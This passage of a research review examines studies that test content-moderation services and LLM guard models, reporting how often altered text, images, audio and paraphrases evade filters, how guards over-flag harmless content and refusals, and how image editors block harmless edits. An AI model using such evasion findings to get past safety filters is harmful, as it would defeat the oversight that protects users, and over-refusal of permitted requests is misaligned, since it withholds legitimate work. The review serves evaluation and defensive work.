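The 83.9 percent is the worst of eleven results for one category of one service. Even the mean of 56.4 percent is not the share of abuse that got past Perspective in use, because most abusive messages arrive unaltered. In the pilot study, 8.2 percent of toxic messages had been altered. If the same held for Perspective's traffic, and users chose all the alterations equally often, then alterations would have let through

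0.082 × 56.4% = 4.6%

of the abuse that Perspective would otherwise have flagged. This is only an illustration, since research collections may not resemble live traffic. MTTM also altered every key word in a message, which worked much better than altering half of them. For people who set out to beat a filter, on the other hand, the highest rate is more relevant than the mean.

### Pictures, video and speech

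*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to text in images, such as screenshots. Three people inspected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and found 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered. From these, the team derived 21 metamorphic relations based on changes to the lettering, the layout of the text or the whole image. Their tool, OASIS, renders a toxic sentence as an image, alters the image, and checks that the verdict on it matches the verdict on the sentence.

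The team tested the versions of the Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent services that were current on 1 March 2023. For every service, the error-finding rate was 2 percent or less for at least one combination of relation and category, and 100 percent for at least one other. However, the services caught 97.8 percent of 150 ordinary toxic images that the team had collected from the internet.

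The results depend on how they are summarized. For abusive text in Google's service, the highest evasion rate was 100 percent, and the plain mean over the 21 relations was 56 percent. The team also published how often each alteration occurred among the 240 images in its pilot study, and weighting the relations by those frequencies lowers the mean to 35 percent. The most common alteration, found in 46 percent of the images, got past Google in only 6 percent of tests.

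A companion study, *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), divided a toxic message among picture, writing and speech, much as an internet meme does. Its tool, DUO, first submits the whole sentence to a company's text filter and keeps it only if the filter flags it, then submits the divided version to the same company's image or video filter. A violation is therefore a disagreement between two classifiers, so DUO comes closer than MTTM to testing layered filters.

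In November 2022, error-finding rates for the five commercial services ranged from 33 to almost 100 percent for images and from 0 to 100 percent for videos. Baidu's image filter let through 99.8 percent of the divided advertisements, while its video filter let through at most 7.6 percent. Unless Baidu's rules for images and videos differ, at least one filter was failing badly. A smaller experiment avoided this uncertainty by moving the same picture and words to the other side of the screen, which cannot make a video harmless. After the move, 3.2 percent of the test videos got through.

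*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called MTAM. Twenty people examined 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, of which 1,603 passed verification. The team derived 14 metamorphic relations, which alter either the sound signal or the pronunciation of the words. They then turned toxic sentences into synthetic speech and tested Gladia and AssemblyAI in English, and Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent in Chinese.

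| Service | Reported rate | Highest rate for a single relation |
|---|---|---|
| Gladia | 38.6% | 96.7% |
| AssemblyAI | 18.3% | 75.8% |
| Baidu | 35.1% | 100% |
| Nextdata | 16.7% | 96.9% |
| Tencent | 51.1% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues write "up to" before the reported rates in their abstract but later call them averages. The detailed results support calling them averages, since plain means over the relations and categories come within about five points of each reported rate. Comparing Tencent's 51.1 percent with Google's 83.9 percent in MTTM therefore doesn't show that audio filters are sturdier than text filters, because the first figure is an average and the second is a maximum.

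The audio samples were also small. The team started with 100 recordings per category and service and lists between 33 and 99 of them as flagged, but the tests may have used fewer. All of Tencent's spam rates are multiples of 1/13 or 1/26, which suggests 13 recordings, although the list gives 33. With so few recordings, chance inflates the highest rate measured across the relations. If the true rate were 50 percent for each of 13 relations, with 13 recordings per relation and independent results, the highest measured rate would average about 73 percent.

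According to Wang and colleagues, most of these services seem to transcribe speech and then classify the transcript. Their academic system for pictures likewise extracts the text with character-recognition software before classifying it. A violation may therefore mean that the first step misread the words and the classifier correctly passed the text it received. The error-finding rate counts these misreadings together with the classifier's own errors.

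### Whether the altered items kept their meaning

All four teams asked people how much they agreed with statements about a sample of altered items, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements included that the item is toxic and that real users might make such an alteration.

| Study | Items rated | Raters | Mean for "toxic" | Mean for "realistic" | Agreement (kappa) |
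|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM, text | 1,100 | 2 | 4.51 | 4.12 | 0.81 |
| OASIS, text in pictures | 210 | 20 | 4.46 | 4.05 | 0.81 |
| DUO, English | 120 | 20 | 4.19 | 3.96 | 0.84 |
| DUO, Chinese | 120 | 20 | 4.29 | 4.15 | 0.81 |
| MTAM, sound | 2,000 | 3 | 4.91 | 4.07 | 0.83 |

Only the DUO raters also judged whether the altered item meant the same as the original sentence, and their mean ratings were 4.46 and 4.59. Toxicity is arguably a better measure for testing a safety filter, because an altered item may lose some of its meaning and still be forbidden. The MTTM raters saw one sentence at a time in shuffled order, so they could not use the original to work out what the altered version was supposed to say.

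The last column gives Randolph's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the share of cases in which two raters agree and k is the number of possible answers, then

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With five possible answers, a kappa of 0.81 means that raters gave the same score about 85 percent of the time. This agreement is high, but raters can also agree that an item is invalid. Testers need to know the share of invalid items, which none of the four studies reports. They can't infer it from a mean rating of 4.51, which could come from ratings of 4 and 5 only, or from 12 percent of ratings at 1 and the rest at 5.

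The alterations seem less likely than general paraphrasing to produce false alarms. Wang and colleagues cite research in which 44 percent of the test cases from leading text-testing tools were false alarms, because the meaning had changed or the grammar was wrong. Copying what real users do avoids much of this, since users need readers to understand their messages. Even so, Wang's *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists false positives among the limitations of MTTM.

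### Retraining on the violations

For MTTM, Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier with the violations they had found. Since outsiders can't retrain a commercial service, they trained their own BERT-based abuse detector on a collection of tweets. They then added 300 altered texts that had got past it to the training data, labelled as toxic, and retrained it. Error-finding rates fell from between 12.0 and 81.4 percent to between 0 and 5.9 percent. Accuracy on the ordinary test tweets fell from 91.5 to 91.2 percent, or by about 15 tweets in 4,960.

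The detector may have learned either to interpret altered text or to treat all altered text as toxic. Both would produce these results, because all 300 added texts were toxic. The accuracy figure does little to distinguish the two explanations. Ordinary tweets contain few such alterations, so accuracy might hardly have changed even if the detector had begun to flag every harmless tweet with an odd spelling. The detector may also have memorized particular strings, because MTTM alters only 20 key words per dataset.

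The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues retested the detector with the same relations that had supplied the training examples. A convincing test of whether retraining made the detector more robust in general would leave one relation out of the retraining and then measure the error-finding rate on that relation. The published result is good evidence that developers can teach a classifier to resist alterations they already know about, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

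The OASIS retraining was less successful. After the team retrained both the character-recognition software and the text classifier on 1,000 failures, between 4 and 36 percent of altered images still got through in tests that again used the same relations. DUO's image classifiers improved more. Retraining each with only 100 added failures reduced their failure rates from 75 to 94 percent before retraining to 2.5 to 5.7 percent after it.

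Of the four studies, only the audio study checked altered harmless items after retraining. Wang and colleagues included harmless clips in both the training and the test data. Their percentages work out to 4 false alarms among 300 harmless test clips before retraining and 12 afterwards. These numbers are small, but an increase is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to treat strange-sounding audio as toxic. The repair was also less complete than the "nearly 0%" in the abstract. For one alteration of insulting speech, the error-finding rate was still 40 percent after retraining, down from 100 percent.

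### Later tests of the same services

The 2023 rates describe the products as they were then. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026. After that date, nobody can repeat the MTTM tests on it.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective again in 2024, along with text services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They sent more than five million queries and ran two of their three experiments twice, a few months apart, with consistent results. Perspective missed 20.9 percent of the toxic texts in a collection of online comments and 75.4 percent in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hate speech that mostly avoids slurs. These rates are shares of all toxic texts, and the texts had not been altered, so they can't be compared with the 83.9 percent in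 MTTM.

Hartmann and colleagues also examined a sample of 1,086 misses by hand. Unusual spellings accounted for at most 3 percent of any service's misses, and implied hate for 19 to 28 percent. This suggests that a test campaign built only on disguised words would overlook most of what the services miss. The services may still handle altered text poorly, since the collections may have contained little of it.

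The same check exposed problems with the reference labels. The two coders judged that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses were not hateful, and they were unsure about another 12 to 18 percent. Their agreement with each other, measured with a different kappa, was 0.59 for misses and 0.61 for false alarms. People seem to agree much less on naturally occurring borderline speech than on altered versions of blatant abuse.

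### False alarms on harmless content

Since MTTM, OASIS and DUO start from toxic items and expect every altered version to stay toxic, they cannot detect over-refusal in a commercial service. Hartmann and colleagues used a metamorphic relation that can. They took a sentence that mentions a group which is often a target of hate, replaced the group's name with that of the corresponding majority group, and compared the two scores:

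d = score with the majority group − score with the targeted group.

A fair service should have a d close to 0. A negative d means that merely naming the targeted group makes a sentence look more hateful to the service. The comparison is invalid if the rest of the sentence relies on a stereotype, so the team mostly used short, explicit sentences, with 25,738 synthetic pairs and 9,190 pairs from real posts.

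Most groups had negative averages, and the effect was usually stronger in harmless sentences. The average for the word "gay" was −0.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.40 to 0.64, past a cut-off of 0.5. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

In the labelled tests, Google's text service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. With only toxic originals in the test, this over-refusal would not have shown up, and the service would have looked nearly perfect on this material.

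Hartmann and colleagues compared each service with the labels, not with the other services, but their figures show that the services disagreed. Google's text service flagged 58.4 percent of the harmless online comments and Perspective, also owned by Google, flagged 3.3 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 55 percent of those comments. Part of the gap may come from how the team matched each service's categories to the labels.

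Neither this audit nor the four studies led by Wang combined services into a stack. A website that blocked a comment whenever either Google service flagged it would have blocked between 58.4 and 61.7 percent of the harmless comments. It would have missed at most 1.8 percent of the toxic ones, compared with 20.9 percent for Perspective alone.

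## Controlled experiments on guard models and refusals

Anyone can download many guard models, so researchers can run them as often as they like and read their scores as well as their labels. This lets them vary the wording of a response, the prompt before it, the language, or the guard itself, one at a time.

### Rewording a response

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guards as output classifiers: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard scores a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cut-off of 0.5. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, answered prompts from the ToxiGen collection and reworded each answer several times. Pinneri and Louizos discarded any rewording that the same model judged to have changed the meaning.

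They sorted the original responses into three groups by score. For each group, they calculated the share of originals that had at least one paraphrase with a different label.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
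| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

These numbers are higher than flip rates, which count every paraphrase separately, because a response counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label. If a response has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 5 percent chance of changing the label, the chance that the response counts as flipped is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

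Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of responses in each group, but judging by the percentages, the unsafe groups were probably small. For example, 35.71 percent is 5 out of 14, and 53.12 percent is 17 out of 32. If 5 of 14 responses flipped, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flip rate would run from about 16 to 61 percent. The confidently safe groups must have been far larger, since a rate of 0.06 percent requires more than 1,500 responses.

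Nearly all the responses seem to have scored as safe, and a small model may well have softened the few unsafe ones while rewording them. The results therefore don't show that the 8B Llama Guard is 200 times as fragile when it judges a response unsafe. In one published example, from a test with unusual writing styles, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and its paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", scored 0.90. The paraphrase changes the meaning by letting in people who have permission, so the guard could reasonably score the two differently.

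It is hard to say how many paraphrases were invalid. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. That figure probably understates the judge's precision on real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were rated that highly. The judge accepted 57 percent of those pairs and 10 percent of the others. At those rates, if 80 percent of the paraphrases had kept their meaning before filtering, about 96 percent of the ones that passed would have kept it. The other 4 percent could still account for many of the flips, since a change in meaning can justify a different label.

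In a small test, Pinneri and Louizos wrote 15 to 18 versions of a refusal by hand and verified that they were equivalent. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Neither sentence is harmful, so the "unsafe" label is the wrong one.

### Training guards to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to repair the guards by training them to give all paraphrases of a response the same target score. When they used the mean or median of the guard's own scores as the target, the training pushed some guards towards becoming classifiers that always answer "safe". The flips largely disappeared, but so did the confidently unsafe group, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell.

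Their solution was to set a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores, so that the outliers do not pull it up. If a few score unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is about the 40th. Averaged over the three groups and six guards, the share of originals with a flip fell from 36 to 15 percent. Accuracy rose by one to three points for five guards and fell slightly for the sixth.

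However, the average gives each group equal weight, so a few dozen unsafe responses count as much as more than a thousand safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos also publish results split only at the cut-off, and these look less favourable. Among originals that the guard labelled safe, the share with a flip rose after training for five of the six guards, including from 0.54 to 1.59 percent for the 8B Llama Guard. Since most responses fell on the safe side, the total number of flips may have increased. In styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk, the rate in the confidently safe group rose for three guards and fell for three.

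Sorting by confidence can also produce an apparent improvement when no decision has changed. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident models, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.29. The label is still "unsafe", but the response moves from the confidently unsafe group to the ambiguous one. For the 9B ShieldGemma, this adjustment cut the rate in the ambiguous group from 50 to 3 percent without changing any labels. Testers who compare guards should therefore publish the number of changed decisions along with any rates by confidence.

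### When the prompt decides the label of the response

Guards that check responses usually see the user's prompt as well, although they are instructed to judge only the response. To test whether the prompt affects the label anyway, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response is harmless whatever the user asked, so the label should always be "safe".

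| Guard | Mean probability of "safe" after a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

Llama Guard 3 had a mean of 16.4 percent, so at least two thirds of the blank responses after unsafe prompts fell below a cut-off of 50 percent. The gap between the two kinds of prompt widened with each version, from 33 to 47 points.

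The results for hand-written refusals support the same conclusion. According to Pinneri and Louizos, the 8B Llama Guard 3 gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96. But after at least one prompt, it scored this sentence 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, which means it rated the sentence as almost certainly unsafe.

The blank-response test covers only the first three versions of Llama Guard, so it does not show whether current guards have the same weakness. Newer guards such as Qwen3Guard also take the conversation as input when they classify a response. The test would be easy to repeat on them because it needs no paraphrases or human labels for the responses.

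Users would rarely notice this fault, because a refusal and a block both withhold the content. It matters more to the design of the stack, because an output classifier that mostly reacts to the prompt repeats the input classifier's work and may add little protection when someone disguises a harmful request as harmless.

### The same request in twelve languages

Translation is another change that should not alter the verdict. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested this in *IndicSafe* on ten general-purpose models, not guards. They wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The responses to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label in only 12.8 percent of cases.

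That is a very strict measure. If each response independently received the prompt's usual label with probability 0.84, all twelve would agree in about 0.84¹², or 12 percent, of cases. And the models were not the only source of variation:

- GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a kappa of about 0.64). If a judge mislabels one response in ten at random, even a perfectly consistent model gets twelve matching labels in only 28 percent of cases.
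- The labels overlap. The annotation guidelines count an appropriate refusal as safe, but "refusal" is also a label of its own. A "safe" in Hindi and a "refusal" in Odia may both be acceptable.
- Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28 of them, or 3.9 percent. If the unchecked translations were equally good, about 38 percent of prompts would have at least one faulty version among the twelve.

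The differences between models are more informative, because all ten received the same translations and were evaluated by the same judge. A less strict consistency score ranged from 58 percent for Mistral 7B to 85 percent for Grok-3. Grok-3 also had the largest share of safe labels, 84 percent, and a model that nearly always gets the same label will score high on consistency.

A guard's accuracy can also depend heavily on the language of the prompt. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guards by F1 score, which is high only if a guard catches most harmful items and most of its flags are correct. On one multilingual collection of prompts, the guard WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, scored 92.1 and 88.4. These are labelled tests and do not count verdict changes on individual prompts, but faulty translations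 or a noisy judge could not easily explain a gap as large as WildGuard's.

### Guards that disagree with one another

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. The most extreme results came from general-purpose models that Hu instructed to act as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo flagged only 10 percent of the benign items, so the two models disagreed on at least 75 percent of them.

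The four dedicated guards were less extreme, but they too made different kinds of error. Hu left a benchmark on everyday morality out of this comparison because the guards are not meant to judge that.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis, 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
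| Mean of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

WildGuard and ShieldGemma must have disagreed on at least 39 percent of the harmful items. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in policy. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, so letting through an item of a fifth type counts as a miss on the benchmark even though it is correct under ShieldGemma's own policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage on two of the benchmarks because their training data overlapped with those benchmarks.

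Some of the disagreement between the general-purpose models comes from the answer format rather than policy. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, then repeated part of the experiment with the letters swapped. The swap should not affect any verdict, but on a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 97 to 33 percent. On the morality benchmark, OLMo went from missing 80 percent of the harmful items to missing 2 percent, while its false alarms rose from 3 to 73 percent. The headline figure of 85 percent therefore partly measures a preference for the letter A. Before comparing two moderators, a tester should check that each one gives the same verdicts when only the answer format changes.

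The Qwen Team tried to separate out borderline cases by adding a third label, "controversial". To find these cases, they trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, had them label data that neither had seen, and marked the items on which the models disagreed. This uses differential testing to find unclear cases rather than faults. It is less certain that the method finds the cases on which real policies differ, because two models can also disagree about an item that is merely hard to understand.

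Developers using Qwen3Guard can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). On the Aegis benchmark, the 8B version has an F1 score of 91.4 when strict and 76.0 when loose. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the loose setting does better, at 81.3 against 68.8. The guard is the same in both settings, so these differences of 12 to 15 points come entirely from how borderline items are treated. The choice also affects how guards rank. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better setting for each one. Using the same setting throughout, whether strict or loose, gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard.

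The Qwen Team found that benchmarks differ more on prompts than on responses. They attribute this to some benchmarks following a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets a borderline prompt through in the expectation that the response will be harmless, while others "prevent at source". Both approaches are reasonable, and a company could deliberately combine a lenient input classifier with a strict output classifier. A tester who did not know this would report disagreements between the two classifiers as faults.

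Researchers can estimate how much policy contributes to disagreement between models by giving every model the same written policy and measuring the disagreement that remains. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, did this with the rules of the social network Bluesky. The models agreed least on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. On those posts, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining differences were between labels such as "porn" and "sexual", which a simple filter would treat alike. Others affected whether a post was acceptable. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it.

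A shared policy text therefore removes only some of the policy differences, because the models still have to interpret it. The models also produced their citations on request, so these may not be the real reasons for their decisions. Testers also cannot assume that every guard will follow a new policy. In the same study, a version of Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14 on ordinary Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

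These experiments show that errors and policy differences both account for much of the disagreement between guards, but they don't measure the share due to each. A raw disagreement rate between guards from different developers is therefore weak evidence of faults. Disagreement between two versions of one guard, or between one guard's answers in two formats, is much easier to interpret.

### From system cards to confirmed failures

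*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful attempt to investigate apparent violations fully. Its framework, LEST, starts from what a company has published about its model, so testers can cite that material when they call a change a fault.

The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 yielded 56 claims about self-harm and mental health, violent and otherwise harmful content, and bias. Only 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Of the rest, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat, 6 concerned a single component in isolation, and 3 were too vague for any prompt to confirm or contradict. The six claims about components are the most relevant to a layered stack, but outside testers cannot check them.

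Moshood and colleagues then selected 97 test prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The prompts covered 17 of the 29 testable claims. For 9 of those 17, a change from refusal to compliance would count as evidence against the claim. Other claims need a different test. For example, one states that models occasionally comply with extreme requests, so an instance of compliance would support it.

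A program created follow-up inputs by paraphrasing the prompts, replacing words with near-synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, switching between first and third person, or replacing one social group with another. It could apply several changes in succession. Automatic checks removed altered prompts that were ungrammatical or unnatural and, for most types of change, those that were too dissimilar to the original. Both models received the 1,836 that remained. Three guard models then classified each response as refusal or compliance by vote.

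The vote produced 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers examined every one, first checking whether the altered prompt kept the harmful intent of the original. If it did, or if this was unclear, they checked whether the model had really complied.

| Result of the human check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The alteration had changed the intent | 159 |
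| No consensus about the intent | 18 |
| The response did not really comply | 94 |
| Unclear whether the response complied | 13 |
| No consensus about the response | 9 |
| Confirmed | 19 |

The largest group consists of invalid follow-up inputs, where the alteration had removed or changed the harmful purpose, so the model may have been right to answer. The automatic checks were not enough to prevent this. In the 94 cases where the model had not really complied, the judges were wrong. Since the judges were guard models, the experiment also shows that such models can be unreliable at deciding whether another model has refused.

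The 19 confirmed changes contradicted 6 of the 9 claims, but this result rests on less evidence than it seems to. A single confirmed change in the mental health category contradicted four of the six claims, all about Claude, because the original prompt was relevant to all four. A fifth claim came from the description of a question-answering benchmark on social bias, but the test that contradicted it was a request for ethnic slurs, and it is debatable whether the claim covers such requests. The researchers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46) on which claims a refusal test can contradict.

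### What the 6.1 percent implies

Of the 312 candidates, 6.1 percent were confirmed. There were 3,417 tests, counting each altered prompt once for each model that had refused the original. The confirmed rate is 0.56 percent of tests, about one sixteenth of the 9.1 percent that the automated procedure alone would have given.

The confirmed share is low even though most of the altered prompts were valid. People judged that 89 percent of a sample of 150 had kept the harmful intent, but only 28 percent of the 312 candidates had. This is because a prompt that has become harmless is much more likely to get an answer. If the sample is representative, the judges flagged about 3 percent of the tests with valid prompts and about 61 percent of those with invalid ones. The confirmed share is even lower than the 31 percent in the invented example of 10,000 pairs, because real failures were rarer here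 and the judges made more mistakes.

Even if a study reports that most of its paraphrases are valid, people still need to check the ones that changed the verdict. The flips that Pinneri and Louizos counted need this check, because no person reviewed them one by one. Their experiment avoids the other source of false alarms, since they read the guards' labels directly and did not need a judge to interpret free text.

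Moshood and colleagues sent each candidate prompt four more times, and the judges labelled about 80 percent of the new responses as compliance. Repeating a test can rule out a chance result, but a person still needs to check whether the alteration made the prompt harmless, because a good model will answer a harmless prompt every time.

The 6.1 percent confirmation rate should not be used to correct the results of other studies, because it varied widely between categories even within this one. People confirmed 13 of 43 candidates (30 percent) for violent and otherwise harmful content, 5 of 209 (2 percent) for bias, and 1 of 60 for mental health. The bias prompts skipped one filter, the guard that removed harmless prompts in the other categories, because it had misjudged too many bias prompts. Replacing one social group with another produced 100 candidates, of which people confirmed only 3.

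Large test campaigns produce too many apparent violations for people to check them all by hand, but checking a random sample is often enough. If reviewers examine 100 and confirm 6, the share of all apparent violations that are real is probably between 3 and 12 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that the raw count can't be used as a failure rate.

Moshood and colleagues examined only the flagged cases, so the other 3,105 tests could include genuine compliance that the judges missed. If the judges missed it in 1 percent of those tests, there would be about 31 more failures, more than the 19 that people confirmed. Estimating the total failure rate therefore requires a second sample, drawn from the tests that appeared to pass.

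## Comparisons of complete image and language systems in use

Comparisons of complete products measure what users get, but they are coarser than experiments on downloaded guards because outsiders see only the result. The companies that run these products can test more, because they can switch off a layer or run a second classifier on real conversations.

### The same instructions for safe and unsafe pictures

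In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editing, where a user uploads a picture and writes an instruction for changing it. The instruction "Improve the quality" is harmless for a holiday photograph but more doubtful for a picture of an execution.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 risk categories such as violence, hate and political content. Each picture is paired with the same nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive details; and three are harmful, such as making unsafe content more prominent. The team sent the resulting 5,940 pairs to four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editing service, and a local copy of the open Qwen model behind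 that service. The 23,760 runs cost about $560. The Google and OpenAI models already had successors when the study appeared in November 2026, so the results do not describe those companies' newest products.

The table shows the percentage of requests that each system blocked, counting persistent errors as blocks.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
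| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 | 0 |

Gemini blocked 87.1 percent of the harmful instructions across both kinds of picture, and GPT blocked 81.6 percent. When the edit was neutral but the picture was unsafe, Gemini blocked only 24.2 percent of requests and GPT only 22.4 percent.

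The fixed instructions make this a metamorphic comparison. If Yang and colleagues had written a new instruction for every picture, a difference in blocking could have come from the wording. Here the tester can keep an instruction t and replace a safe picture with an unsafe one, which should never make the system more willing to carry out the edit. The two pictures are unrelated, so the relation applies to groups and not to single pairs:

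B(unsafe, t) ≥ B(safe, t),

where B is the share of requests blocked. The averages in the table satisfy it for all three kinds of instruction. For neutral edits, unsafe pictures raised the share blocked by about 14 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for GPT, which is far too much for chance. "Vision-blind" is therefore an exaggeration.

For harmful instructions, the gap between safe and unsafe pictures shrinks to 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. Yang and colleagues conclude that the text overrides the picture. But the gap would shrink in any stack where each layer can block a request by itself, because the text filter leaves few requests for the image filter to stop. Gemini allowed 13.1 percent of the harmful instructions on safe pictures. If unsafe pictures had reduced that share by the same proportion as they did for neutral edits, it would have fallen to 11.1 percent,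 a gap of two points. The same calculation for GPT gives a gap of three points. The observed gaps are smaller, but the difference is too small to show that these systems ignore the picture whenever the text is harmful.

GPT blocked every request that used one of the harmful instructions and allowed a third of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation service gave both texts the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that a keyword such as "inappropriate" triggered the filter. The first instruction asks the system to add unsafe elements and the second to emphasize existing ones, so there may also be a good reason to treat them differently. Repeating the test without the suspected keyword in the first instruction would help show whether the keyword caused the blocking.

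As a control, Yang and colleagues applied the nine instructions to 200 everyday photographs. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to these photographs, and GPT blocked 0.7 percent. Yang and colleagues compare these figures with 14.0 and 11.5 percent on the benchmark, but the benchmark figures include risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures. For safe pictures alone, the rates in the table average 10.9 and 7.0 percent. Gemini therefore blocked edits to harmless pictures on sensitive themes about three times as often as edits to everyday photographs, and GPT about ten times as often.

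### Which pictures are unsafe, and which edits

The pictures came from an existing collection whose creators had labelled them safe or unsafe. Within each category, Yang and colleagues kept the safe pictures with the lowest scores from OpenAI's moderation service and the unsafe pictures with the highest. This removes many borderline cases, but it also favours pictures that OpenAI's classifier recognizes. If the filters around gpt-image-1-mini resemble that classifier, GPT had an easier test than Gemini. Harmful pictures that the moderation service overlooked were unlikely to be selected, so the benchmark barely tests how any system handles them. Even the selected unsafe pictures had a mean score of only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting pictures by the scores of several companies' classifiers, or by human ratings of severity, would make the comparison fairer.

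The categories come from a content policy that OpenAI published in 2022, and some are very broad: "Political" covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests. GPT allowed 70.4 percent of requests on unsafe political pictures and Gemini allowed 34.8 percent, which Yang and colleagues present as inconsistent safety awareness. A system that blocked all the harmful instructions and allowed all the others would have allowed 66.7 percent, so GPT's figure is not obviously too high. According to the study's survey of policies, OpenAI prohibits political content and Google's policy does not address it, so the stricter system came from the company with the more lenient written policy. This is a good reason to ask Google what Gemini is supposed to do, but it does not establish which system made more errors.

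The larger dispute is whether a system should block neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues count such blocks as an advantage, though they call the question debatable. Brightening a harmful picture that already exists may add no new harm, but a sharper copy of a sexual or hateful picture may be more useful to someone who wants to spread it. Until a company's policy settles the question, the 24.2 and 22.4 percent figures show where the systems set their limits and are not error rates.

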